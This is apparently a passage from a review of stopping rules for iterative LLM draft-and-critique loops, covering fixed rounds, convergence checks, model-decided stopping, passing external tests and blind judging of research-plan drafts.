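The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. There is some support for a small number, because the first rounds bring most of the gain in the formula, and GPT-4o mini's limitations mostly got worse in the second round of feedback. But the right number depends on the plan, since even one round may be too many for a sound plan and two may be too few to repair a serious fault.

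Another approach is to stop when the text stops changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) converts each draft into numbers that represent its meaning and measures the distance between successive drafts. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a model refines a text repeatedly, the changes shrink quickly and then stay small. The paper proposes stopping after several small changes in a row.

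Stopping when the text no longer changes saves computing, but a stable text isn't necessarily a good one. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, about half to 70% of the failed runs, depending on the task, ended with three identical drafts. This rule would have stopped those runs with known faults still in place.

*AstroReview* (2025) describes a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, which are close to research plans. The system stops when two successive drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and the score changes by less than one point, or after three rounds. It uses both conditions because its generator sometimes made only superficial edits and its reviewer then repeated the same comments. But similar drafts with similar scores could mean either that the proposal is good or that the generator has failed to improve it. The list of unresolved comments would help distinguish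 these cases.

A pipeline can also let a model decide when to stop. Bohnet and colleagues' critic approved bad plans too early when its prompt was vague. The reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues never approved anything, but the agents stopped anyway with hours left before the deadline. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), in which a model rearranges code to make it run faster, found that the model often stopped too soon, either after one large improvement or after several failures. The system could tell the model to continue, and also restarted the whole process several times.

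The strongest evidence supports stopping when an outside test passes. In *Feedback Over Form*, each forced round of revision nearly always caused a net loss, but the number of solved problems rose with each round if the system stopped revising a program as soon as it passed its tests. Stopping protected the working programs and limited later rounds to the faulty ones.

No test covers a whole research plan, but parts of it can be checked. Once someone has confirmed that the sleep questionnaire suits students and that the sample size is right, the pipeline could block changes to those parts unless a critic provides new evidence. This would lower the break rate even if the critic kept raising false alarms. The rule would need exceptions for some later changes, such as a new outcome measure that requires a different sample size.

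Deciding when to stop is also separate from deciding which version to keep. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), a study that refined instructions for labelling classroom dialogue, suggests stopping after two consecutive rounds with almost no improvement, then choosing the version that performs best on data not used in the revisions, instead of assuming that the latest is best. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) also treats choosing an earlier version as part of the stopping problem, and bases the decision to stop on repeated comparisons.

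A judge could compare each new draft of a research plan with the best one so far, without knowing which is newer, and keep the one it prefers. Suppose a revision is equally likely to improve or worsen a plan by one point. Accepting every revision then gains nothing on average. If the judge picks the better draft 70% of the time, each comparison gains an average of 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2 points. The gain disappears if the judge only guesses, and it becomes a loss if the judge prefers padded plans and the revisions mostly add padding.
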